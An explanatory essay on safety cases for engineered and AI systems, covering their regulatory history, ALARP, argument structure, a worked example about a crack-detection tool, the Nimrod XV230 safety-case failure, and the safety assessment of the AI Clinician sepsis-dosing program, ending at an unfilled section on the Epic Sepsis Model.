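# Safety cases for AI systems and the evidence of mature assurance

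## What a safety case is and how it is built

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, normally before the system goes into service, and keeps it up to date until the system is retired. Regulators and independent assessors read it and look for flaws in the argument and evidence. In Britain, nuclear power stations, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft need one, and some AI companies now include safety cases in their policies. Engineers use the wider term "assurance case" for the same kind of argument about any property, such as security, fairness or the lawful use of data.

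The word "acceptably" in the definition implies that some danger will remain, so somebody has to say how much is acceptable. The definition also limits the claim to a particular use and setting, so a good safety case for a van on public roads does not justify driving it across a ploughed field with an uneven load.

### From checklists to arguments

Safety cases go back to a nuclear accident. In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire. Parliament responded with the country's first Nuclear Installations Act (1959) and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the nuclear industry's adoption of safety cases from 1965, when the Act was revised.

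Under the older, prescriptive approach to regulation, a regulator set detailed technical requirements and a company claimed safety by meeting them. Under the newer, goal-based approach, the regulator sets the goal and the company has to show how it meets that goal. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews six British industries and gives the usual reasons for the change: a company can meet every requirement on a list without understanding its own risks, and a fixed list can hold back an industry whose technology changes quickly.

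Other industries followed, mostly after fatal accidents. On 6 July 1988 explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should have to submit a safety case for every installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). A long list of prescribed measures had not prevented the disaster, as the health-management magazine HSJ later pointed out to hospitals. The railways got their safety case regulations in 1994, after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham crash, but also because privatisation had split one railway into many companies that now had to explain their risks to one another. In 1996 the defence ministry made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment. Medicine adopted the method late and unevenly, chiefly for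 infusion pumps and hospital software. High-rise housing came last, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

Cullen thought that a safety case should mainly assure the operators themselves that they had looked for their dangers systematically, and only secondarily satisfy the regulator. Without that attitude, the case turns into paperwork, as it did for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006.

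Nobody really knows how well safety cases work. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation works better with safety cases than without them. Airliners have an extremely low accident rate, and the regulators who certify them do not ask for safety cases. A review of Britain's rules for major chemical hazards, which do require safety cases, found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced accident risk. A study of oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand reported that the sector still regarded safety cases as the most effective approach available, but that is a finding about opinion. Industries adopted safety cases because open reasoning seemed obviously better than hidden reasoning, and nine years after Sujan and colleagues' work, Habli and colleagues conceded that this was still the position.

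This matters for AI because much of the early writing on AI safety cases relies on the authority of the older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that this is justified only if AI safety cases adopt the older techniques as well as the name. One could go further and say that, even with the techniques, the older industries offer a well-developed discipline and considerable experience, but no proof that the discipline prevents accidents.

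### Hazard, risk and what remains

Safety engineers use a few basic terms more strictly than most people do. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A loose roof tile is a hazard, and its fall is a hazardous event. The risk depends on how likely the tile is to hit somebody and how badly it would hurt them.

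Engineers first try to remove a hazard. If they cannot, they try to make the harm less likely or less severe. They record each hazard and its controls in a hazard log. The residual risk is the risk that remains with all the chosen safeguards in place. A person or body, which Feakins and colleagues call the risk owner, must either accept that risk or spend more to reduce it.

British law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually render as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 court case over the death of a coal miner. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the sacrifice in money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A measure fails an ordinary cost-benefit analysis as soon as its cost exceeds the value of the harm it would avert, but under ALARP the employer may refuse it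 only when the cost is many times that value. So a guard rail that costs £1.2 million and averts £1 million of expected harm would fail the ordinary analysis, but ALARP would very probably require it. British regulators have never fixed how many times greater the cost must be. They expect employers to follow good industry practice first and to treat the arithmetic as an aid to expert judgement.

In practice, regulators divide risks into three regions. An operator may not run a system whose risks fall in the highest region, and need not further reduce risks in the lowest. In the tolerable region between them, the operator may go ahead only after reducing the risks to a level that is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

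The principle has critics. British Rail once calculated that automatic train protection across the whole network would cost far more than it was worth, and its decision not to install it drew heavy criticism from people who believed a company should prevent every accident it can. Feakins and colleagues raise a difficulty specific to AI: if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity term would seem to be infinite. They offer ALARP as a solution, but it is hard to see how it could work, since the test weighs cost against harm averted, and an infinite harm would justify any cost. Someone would have to put a bound on the harm or declare the risk unacceptable, and the formula does not determine either choice.

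### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the brakes stop the train within 900 metres". Evidence is a test result, record or analysis that establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and writers leave it out more often than the claim or the evidence. For example, a brake test on dry track supports the claim about the train only if there is also reason to think that wet track makes no difference or that the train will never run on it.

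Writers of a safety case break large claims into smaller ones until each is small enough to settle with a piece of evidence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors, gives an example of how to do this but doesn't prescribe a method. In its example, a writer can restate a claim more precisely, replace it with an equivalent one, divide it into parts, calculate it from contributing values, or close it off with evidence. One of the guide's sample top claims is that operators can safely restart a reactor with its graphite in its present condition and run it for a set number of years. "Safely" and "present condition" are vague, so the claims underneath have to make them exact. The guide also states that evidence has no value unless it links to a claim.

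Two notations are commonly used to draw safety cases. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) uses a different kind of box for each of its three parts. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the 1990s, calls claims "goals" and draws them as rectangles. A "strategy" explains how a goal divides into smaller goals, a "solution" points to the evidence, and other symbols hold context and assumptions. Feakins and colleagues cite a figure that about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN by 2014. The choice of notation matters less than the reasoning it records. The Office for Nuclear Regulation warns that a detailed diagram can give an illusion of rigour, and reports that companies that began by buying the software tools got little from them.

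### A small case, built step by step

Newcomers usually find it hardest to turn a hazard into a number. Habli and colleagues illustrate this step with a satellite that carries a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot wildfires. One hazard is that firefighters miss a fire, so the system has to place a fire within 200 metres of its true position, raise the alarm within three hours of the start, and find 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures. The other hazard is that crews drive to a fire that does not exist, so the system may raise false alarms no more often than the existing service does, about 52 a month. Each figure is an acceptance criterion, a level fixed in advance at which a claim counts as met.

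An invented tool can show the rest of the structure. Suppose a county council sends inspectors to photograph its concrete footbridges, and a program called CrackSort looks for cracks in the photographs and decides which bridges an engineer should visit first. A much-shortened safety case might run like this:

- Top claim: CrackSort is acceptably safe for setting the order in which engineers visit the county's concrete footbridges.
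- Operating context: trained inspectors take the photographs in daylight with the council's own cameras, and an engineer still visits every bridge at least once every two years.
- Argument: CrackSort can do harm only by delaying an engineer's visit to a dangerous bridge, so the case must deal with each way in which it could cause a delay.
  - Hazard 1: CrackSort overlooks a serious crack and puts the bridge low on the list.
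    - Sub-claim: CrackSort finds at least 95% of serious cracks.
    - Evidence: in a test on 600 photographs of serious cracks, it found 588.
  - Hazard 2: false alarms fill the engineers' diaries, and they reach a dangerous bridge late.
    - Sub-claim: CrackSort raises no more false alarms than the staff who sort the photographs now.
    - Evidence: a three-month trial in which staff and program sorted the same photographs.

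The evidence for the first sub-claim is strong overall but weaker for wet concrete. CrackSort found 98% of the cracks in the 600 photographs, and after allowing for chance (a 95% confidence interval), the true rate should be above 96%. A reviewer then asks about the weather and learns that 40 of the photographs show wet concrete. CrackSort found only 33 of the cracks in those 40 (82.5%), compared with 555 of 560 on dry concrete. In a wet county, it could miss cracks at this higher rate for most of the winter.

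An objection like this is called a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, a step in the argument or a piece of evidence. Nuclear inspectors are supposed to ask whether a case deals with counter-claims, and a case that lists no doubts should worry them. The council can answer this defeater by gathering more photographs of wet bridges, retraining the program and testing it again. Or it can narrow the operating context to dry concrete and have the camera app reject wet surfaces, but it would then need to add a sub-claim, with evidence, that the app can tell wet from dry.

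Suppose the council takes the second course. The residual risk is that CrackSort still misses about one serious crack in 110, and the two-yearly visit may come too late for some of those. Having a second person check every photograph would reduce this risk, and the council may decline to pay for that only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm averted. The chief bridge engineer, or whoever else is responsible for the risk, then signs the decision.

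### What changes when the system learns

Safety cases were developed for machines that engineers had specified. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the older pattern: the designers know what each part should do, the same input gives the same output, and once the system has passed its checks, the case stays largely settled until somebody changes the design. Most of this does not hold for AI. CrackSort learned what a crack looks like from examples, so there is no specification of a crack to check it against. Nor can an engineer tell why it failed on wet concrete by inspecting the program. People find out what such a system can do by testing it after training, and sometimes only after the public has started using it.

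Safety cases are harder to build for general-purpose models. A safety case must cover the operating context as well as the system, but a company that trains a large language model does not know whether its customers will use it to draft letters or to sort bridge photographs. The customer knows the context but may not control the model. If the council ran CrackSort on a model rented from a supplier, the supplier could replace the model overnight, and the test on 600 photographs would describe a program no longer in use. Even if the program stays the same, the test results can become outdated when conditions change, for example when the council buys new cameras or contractors start to patch bridges with a different concrete. Safety cases therefore rely more than they used to on in-service monitoring, the collection of safety data after a system goes into use.

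Lee and colleagues describe only a limited break from older safety cases, which already dealt with probabilities, fallible operators and gradual wear. In their account, the difference is where the uncertainty lies and when it becomes apparent.

They also see a shift in what counts as proof, from how a system was designed to how it behaves, but they disagree with Feakins and colleagues, who consider this shift a mistake. Feakins and colleagues write that an airliner is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. They think an AI developer should likewise show what it did early on, such as how it chose its training data to keep out dangerous knowledge. Both positions have merit. Tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to test, as the wet bridges show. But an aircraft engineer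 can predict from a drawing how a wing will bend, while nobody can yet predict a large model's behaviour from its training data in a comparable way. A record of careful development therefore strengthens an AI safety case, but for now it is weaker evidence than it is in aviation.

### Two current answers

Habli and colleagues at the University of York propose a general plan for AI safety cases called the BIG argument, which stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. "Balanced" means that the case openly weighs safety against other values. For example, a robot that helps a disabled person dress has to watch them while they are partly undressed, and watching more closely may improve their safety at the expense of their dignity. "Integrated" means that the case connects technical claims to claims about people and organisations, so that a reader can trace a clinical hazard to the training target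 meant to prevent it. "Grounded" means that the case follows established safety engineering practice and starts from hazards, even when the technology is new.

The plan has four linked arguments. The ethical argument, at the top, is about whether benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's freedom fall fairly on everyone affected. A system that gave one group all the risk and another all the benefit would fail this test. Beneath the ethical argument, a system argument covers the whole product in its surroundings and has to show that the system stays safe both inside and outside its operating context. At the bottom are two arguments about the AI models. A model trained for one purpose has to meet requirements passed down from the system argument through a York method called AMLAS. For a general-purpose model, the developer argues instead that its dangerous capabilities are absent or under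 control.

The BIG argument is attractive because its levels connect. Each test score at the bottom has to be tied to a hazard higher up, and each hazard to somebody's interests. But the argument is so far only a template. The paper's examples come from different systems and each illustrate one piece of it, so no single product is taken through all the levels. The York team calls the need for real case studies urgent.

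Lee and colleagues, most of them at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, start from the other end. They read 112 studies and sorted the parts from which people build safety cases. The sorting of claims is the most useful, because different claims fail in different ways. Applied to CrackSort, it looks like this:

| Type of claim | CrackSort version | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
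| Absolute | CrackSort is acceptably safe for ranking footbridges | Any serious hazard that the case leaves out |
| Marginal | Engineers reach dangerous bridges no later than they did under manual sorting | Manual sorting was poor to begin with |
| Constrained | CrackSort is safe on dry concrete photographed in daylight | Inspectors upload photographs outside those limits |
| Capability-limited | CrackSort can reorder visits but cannot cancel one | A later update gives it the power to cancel |

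Arguments fall into six types. A writer can show that several safeguards together cover the danger, compare the system with an existing one, estimate the risk against a threshold, explain what caused a past failure and how the fix removes it, show that the system lacks or cannot use a dangerous capability, or point to compliance with a recognised standard. The last type warrants caution, because "We followed the framework, and nothing that follows the framework is unacceptably risky" is the old checklist reworded as an argument. The seven families of evidence are tests, benchmark comparisons, risk models, expert judgement, mathematical proof, field records and studies of a model's internal workings.

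Many of the 112 studies claimed that a system was "no worse" than another without stating how good the other was or how much worse a system could be and still count as "no worse". Standards for evidence quality varied widely, and at most a tenth of the studies tied their claims to monitoring after release.

The team's own trial shows how hard the first gap is to close. An Australian government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders, the bids that companies submit for public contracts, with the language model GPT-4o. No correct score exists for a tender, so the team made the marginal claim that the new pairing is at least as safe, fair and reliable as two humans. On 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency averaged 3.0% between two humans and 2.8% between a human and the AI. The acceptance threshold was 5%. If that threshold limits the difference between the two pairings, as in the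 method's formula, the new pairing could have reached 8% inconsistency, more than double the human figure, and still passed. Two reviewers who agree can also both be wrong. The taxonomy did make these weak points easy to find, which is part of the purpose of a safety case.

### What a safety case is not

Several other documents resemble safety cases and serve some of the same purposes. One is the risk assessment, which identifies hazards and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. A safety case builds on a risk assessment by adding an argument that the controls are good enough and the remaining risk is acceptable. For CrackSort, the risk assessment would contain the two hazards and their ratings, but not an argument for the top claim.

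An audit checks whether an organisation did what it was supposed to do. An auditor might confirm that the council ran its test on 600 photographs and filed the results correctly, without asking whether any of the bridges were wet. A certificate records someone's decision that a system has met a requirement. A regulator may grant one based on a safety case, but the certificate does not contain the reasons for the decision, and it can remain on display after the system has changed.

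A system card is the report that an AI developer publishes about a new model, with test results, known risks and the safeguards it has added. Feakins and colleagues treat system cards as implicit risk documentation. System cards contain much of the evidence that a safety case would need. However, they generally have no top claim for that evidence to support, and no single operating context, because the developer does not know where the model will be used. A council that built CrackSort on somebody else's model could cite the system card as evidence, but it would still have to write the safety case.

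A well-structured safety case can still be wrong, so a reader of CrackSort's would want to ask the council five questions. Does the tool work on real bridges in February as well as on test photographs? Does it suit the cameras, the engineers' schedules and the habits of staff who may look less closely once they have the tool? If a bridge fails, who is responsible among the supplier, the council and the engineer who signed? Was it lawful to collect and use the data, including the faces of people who happened to be crossing? Who checked all this, how independent were they, and what access did they have? Hospitals, police forces, carmakers and AI companies have had to face the same questions about systems that people already use.

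## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that failed

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded in mid-air over southern Afghanistan after refuelling from a tanker aircraft, killing all 14 people aboard. It was Britain's largest loss of service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War of 1982. Eighteen months before the explosion, the aircraft's manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet.

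The Nimrod was a 1960s design with no AI in it, but it is the best-documented example of a safety case going wrong. In December 2007 the defence secretary appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate the wider causes of the loss. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), covers more than 30 years of the aircraft's history and blames particular companies, teams and managers.

### How the fire started

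XV230 was a reconnaissance aircraft developed from the Comet airliner and in service since 1969. A pipe called the cross-feed duct carried air at about 400 degrees through a bay low in the fuselage, close to fuel pipes. The manufacturer extended the hot pipework in about 1979 to supply extra air conditioning, and fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. According to the Review's executive summary, these three design decisions together made the fire possible. Haddon-Cave thought it most likely that a tank overflowed during refuelling and that the fuel ran back along the outside of the fuselage, seeped in through the joints and met the hot pipe. The second most likely source was a leaking fuel coupling.

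Some doubt remains about the cause, because enemy forces cut short the work at the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, said the cause would "never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*).

If Haddon-Cave's preferred explanation is right, nothing on the aircraft broke. The Military Aviation Authority, a regulator that the ministry set up after the accident, stresses in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that the tank's overflow valve and the duct both worked as designed and that the crew flew the aircraft correctly. Checking each part for faults would therefore have missed the danger. Somebody had to ask what would happen when two working parts sat so close together, and a safety case is meant to make people ask that sort of question.

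### What went wrong with the safety case

Work on the Nimrod safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

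Most of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they saw the safety case as a write-up of what they already knew. But the in-flight refuelling equipment was much newer than the aircraft, and the RAF had been working the fleet harder since the late 1990s, so the early decades were weak evidence of the risk in 2005. The record also contained warnings. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had become so familiar that they no longer caused alarm. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have alerted people to the danger.

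BAE Systems handed over its work with 40% of the hazards still "open" and 30% "unclassified", meaning they had no risk rating. The two groups overlapped, and Hazard H73, the fire risk from the cross-feed duct, was in both. A hazard log can properly contain open entries, since they show where work remains. But the Review found that, at meetings in 2004, BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how much it had left open, and gave the impression that the job was finished. The ministry's project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable", on grounds that Haddon-Cave called manifestly inadequate.

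The safety case also misdescribed the aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority lists the errors, including these four:

| According to the safety case | On the real aircraft |
|---|---|
| A detection and suppression system would deal with a fire in the bay | The bay had neither |
| The cross-feed duct carried hot air only during engine start | It did so routinely throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the hot pipes cooler | The insulation had gaps, was worn in places and was missing from some sections |
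| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 |

Aircrew or mechanics could have corrected most of this in an afternoon, but hardly any of them knew the document existed. In a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, had helped write it. The project team, which the Review said had "outsourced its thinking", passed the work to the manufacturer, put a fairly junior person in charge of managing it, and did not read the manufacturer's reports carefully.

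QinetiQ should have caught these failings. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, asked no searching questions and approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

The finished safety case was of little use to anyone who flew or repaired a Nimrod. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, near Manchester, gave full access to it.

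Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. His conclusion is persuasive, though it can't be proved, because H73 was already in the log and needed only a competent person to follow it up. Other things failed besides the safety case. The ministry was reorganising itself and trying to cut logistics costs by 20% in five years, and *The Nimrod Review* describes how financial targets pushed safety aside. A 1998 report had warned of overstretch in the Nimrod force. If the replacement aircraft had arrived on time, XV230 would probably have left service before 2006. The day after the Review came out, BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in its own procedures (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, 2009).

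### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases in general, not just the Nimrod's, had produced a culture of "paper safety", in which people focused on documents declaring equipment safe and neglected the equipment itself. He listed twelve shortcomings. For example, consultants who might never have seen the aircraft padded their reports to justify their invoices. The reports gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones and described old aircraft as originally designed, ignoring decades of wear. Auditors checked that people had followed the process without assessing whether the safety argument was sound.

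Few of these complaints were new. Lord Cullen, who had recommended safety cases for oil platforms after Piper Alpha, heard similar complaints a decade later at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A senior railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". The Office for Nuclear Regulation now devotes an appendix of its guide for inspectors to the Nimrod shortcomings, so at least one civil regulator thinks its industry could repeat them.

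### The confirmation-bias objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the safety case method is part of the problem, and not only the people who used it badly. She has criticised it in papers since 2011, including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. The top claim of a safety case is that the system is safe, and whoever pays its writers usually wants that to be true. A council officer who has to show that CrackSort is safe, for example, will be pleased with its overall score and may never ask about wet concrete.

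The bias may also spread to the people who check the work. Leveson has suggested that a regulator who follows a well-made argument from top to bottom adopts its writer's view of the system, when the regulator's job is to challenge the argument. The engineer Chris Hobbs, in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes another problem, a "paperwork culture", with Nimrod as the example, in which employees spend so much time writing elaborate safety arguments that they have little left for improving safety.

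Not everyone accepts that safety cases are especially prone to this bias. In *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin asked why assessors of civil airliners, who mostly work without safety cases, do not suffer from the same bias "in spades". A contributor to a related discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that submitted the same material for the same equipment under both systems, and had seen no systematic difference in how assessors treated it. These are experienced people's impressions, not measurements, and even if they are right, both groups of assessors may be biased.

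Nimrod supports Leveson's argument only up to a point. The people involved believed the aircraft was safe before anyone started writing the safety case, so the method did not give them that belief. It turned the belief into an official document that other people then relied on. The fire suppression system is the worst example, because anyone who read that the bay had one had less reason to keep worrying about a fire there.

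Defenders of safety cases have three main replies, one of which is that someone independent should challenge each case. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose 2008 article on the "traps" of safety cases Haddon-Cave recommended, wrote that the method needs people skilled at finding flaws in a case as well as people who can write one, and that organisations tend to forget the need for critics. The Military Aviation Authority compares the writer to a defence lawyer, whose one-sidedness does little harm as long as somebody cross-examines. The comparison is good, but the Nimrod nominally had an independent adviser too. A challenger is useful only if they read the reports, know the equipment and are willing to refuse to sign.

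Another reply is to write the counter-arguments into the case. Next to the claim that a suppression system would put out a fire in the bay, the writers would have had to record a defeater such as "nobody has confirmed that the system is installed", and then answer it or leave it visibly unanswered. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid gave the Review similar advice. They wanted writers to argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and to point out where the controls still fell short. This makes it harder to hide a gap, though a biased writer can still choose weak objections and rebut those. Some methods score how much confidence an argument deserves, but the scores depend on the same people's judgement.

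The third reply is to use the safety case throughout the system's life. Kelly proposed a preliminary version when the requirements are set, an interim one after the first design and an operational one just before service. An early version can still change the design, whereas one written after the design is final tends to become what he called an "apologetic safety case", which explains why each flaw is acceptable. Once the system is in service, the safety case should be corrected using reports from crews and mechanics. On the Nimrod, the leak records alone would have overturned the figure of one in a million. Feakins and colleagues fear that developers of advanced AI models are drifting towards paper safety because they argue mainly from tests on a finished model.

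Habli, Alexander and Hawkins take a fair middle position in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* They dismiss some criticisms, such as the claim that people only write safety cases at the end of development, but regard confirmation bias as a credible risk. None of the three replies removes that risk, but together they make it more likely that somebody who does not share the writer's hopes will find a mistake in time.

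### The risk case

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but change its name to "risk case". He argued that the new name would remind everyone that the task was to manage risk, not to assume safety. He wanted the armed services and their regulator to write the risk case themselves, with a major role for front-line crews and mechanics, and to keep it short, easy to understand and in proportion to the danger. He proposed defining it as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP."

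The ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, as he noted in a statement that December, but it refused to adopt the new name, "risk case". *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, a 2012 audit by the MAA External Audit Panel, gives the ministry's reasons. People across defence and civil industry already understood the term "safety case", and a second term would confuse them without adding anything. Feakins and colleagues write that the ministry rejected risk cases, which is true of the name but misleading about the rest, because the ministry agreed in principle to take charge of its safety cases, although manufacturers would still supply the initial design case. It also agreed to involve front-line staff.

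I doubt the name would have made much difference.

The proposed definition still requires "confirmation", so a biased author could have written a risk case as easily as a safety case. The agreed reforms were slow to take effect. The 2012 panel found that front-line staff were increasingly involved, but it did not examine in detail whether safety cases had become shorter. The ministry had accepted the new definition for military aviation, yet the later Military Aviation Authority manual still defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe. According to the same manual, military safety cases were too often collections of evidence with nothing connecting it to the claim.

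### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Nobody has shown that safety cases make systems safer, as Sujan and colleagues found. Even opinions of them were poorly documented for a long time, so *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) surveyed safety experts. Such surveys can show whether engineers find safety cases useful, but not whether fewer people die as a result.

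The obvious comparisons are also inconclusive. Airliners are very safe without a single overall safety case, but the Military Aviation Authority points out that manufacturers, maintenance firms and airlines each make a safety argument for their own part of the work, and that airlines fly in stable, well-understood conditions. Comparing military accidents before and after the Review would not isolate the effect of better safety cases, because the ministry introduced a new regulator, new accountable commanders and new incident reporting at about the same time. Nimrod is only one case, and it drew this much scrutiny because the aircraft crashed. There would have been no public inquiry into a safety case that prevented a crash by leading an engineer to move a pipe.

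Habli, Alexander and Hawkins add that most other safety activities have not been shown to be effective or worth their cost. This is a reason not to single out safety cases for criticism, but it is not evidence that they work. An organisation could at least record which hazards its staff discovered while writing a safety case and what they changed as a result. A count of zero after four years and £400,000 would be a strong reason to doubt the value of the exercise, although a higher count would not prove that accidents had fallen.

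## Sepsis software in hospitals: does it work where it is used?

The Nimrod safety case described an aircraft that differed from the real one. A hospital can make a similar mistake if it relies on tests done on other hospitals' patients when it buys software. The software's safety case also needs evidence of effectiveness, meaning that the system achieves its intended result in real use, because a warning does not protect patients if it comes too late or if staff have learned to ignore it.

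Two sepsis programs show how hard that evidence is to get. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The condition is harder to recognise while it develops than afterwards, and delays in treatment lead to deaths. The AI Clinician recommends drug doses, and the Epic Sepsis Model warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis.

### A program that recommends doses

Doctors treat the low blood pressure of severe sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little of either can starve the organs of blood, and too much can also damage them. Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician to recommend doses of both. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) reports that the system uses 48 items from a patient's record to suggest broad dose ranges for each four-hour period.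 It learned from old records by reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for the decisions that earn the most reward over time. The reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days later and negative if not.

Records leave out some of what a doctor can see at the bedside, so the program could recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already. The program also doesn't use the patient's earlier states, so it could recommend sudden dose changes that most doctors would avoid.

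Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, looked for dangerous recommendations using AMLAS, the York method for arguing that a trained model is safe. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide both a process and template arguments. The process has six stages, which developers work through while they build the model:

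1. Scoping: describe the system, its setting and its hazards, and decide what the model has to do to keep people safe.
2. Safety requirements: turn that duty into limits that a test can check.
3. Data management: specify what the training and test data must contain, and check that they contain it.
4. Model learning: train the model to meet the requirements, and record the choices made.
5. Verification: test the model against the requirements on data it has not seen.
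6. Deployment: install the model in the wider system and check that it still meets the requirements there.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied the full AMLAS process to emergency braking for pedestrians and reports that it produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. York designed AMLAS for programs that learn from labelled examples, as *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes, so Festor and colleagues had to adapt its principles to reinforcement learning. They concentrated on requirements, training and testing, relied on the original AI Clinician paper for data management, and did no testing on wards.

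The requirements were difficult to write because doctors disagree about the best treatment for sepsis. The team therefore used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four decisions that look plainly dangerous, which involve giving too little or too much of each treatment. They then searched for these decisions at 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III, an open database of American intensive-care records.

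| Hazardous decision | Decision points where it could arise | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, for a patient with low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| The maximum vasopressor dose, for a patient with high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, for a patient with low blood pressure who is probably short of fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| The maximum fluid dose, for a patient with normal blood pressure who already has too much fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

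Doctors made at least one of these decisions at 21,489 points, or 2.2% of the total. The AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079 points, between 6% and 7% fewer. It did better than the doctors on three of the four hazards. On the rarest, withholding fluid from a patient who was short of it, the difference could have been due to chance.

The team then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for every hazardous decision in the training records. The new version recommended 18,929 such decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors made. It also suggested low doses of vasopressor more often, perhaps to correct low blood pressure that doctors had left untreated. Its estimated value, in the program's own reward points, fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors. Festor and colleagues conclude that the program became safer with little loss of performance. But nobody had treated patients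 according to either version, so the team estimated both values from the records of doctors who often chose different treatments.

The 12% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. The team penalised four types of decision and then counted the same four in the training records. The result confirms that the penalty worked, but it is little evidence about hazards outside those four. Festor and colleagues name several, such as giving a large dose of fluid to a patient with heart failure. A penalty also only discourages hazardous decisions, and the retrained program still recommended nearly 19,000 of them. Since all four hazards depend on recorded measurements, a simple rule outside the model could have blocked every such decision, although it would also have blocked the few that were right for an unusual patient.

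The doctors' figure is an uncertain benchmark too. Many of the doctors who left low blood pressure untreated had patients who were otherwise fairly well, and they may have chosen to wait. Doctors sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately after a brain haemorrhage. The records also included some dying patients for whom doctors had stopped active treatment, although the team tried to exclude them. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) calls this last problem the "palliative confounder", because a program can score well by imitating care that was not meant to cure. The paper describes the use of such programs on real patients as still "far from reality", mainly because the methods for evaluating them are poor.

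Moving the AI Clinician to emergency departments would cause further problems. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in medicine, describes a study of whether it could work there. Fewer than 1% of emergency patients had complete data by the sixth hour.

So the study supports the narrow claim that, on past intensive-care records, the retrained program suggested four listed mistakes somewhat less often than doctors appeared to make them. That is useful early evidence for a safety case, but Festor and colleagues call the approach necessary, not sufficient.

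### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

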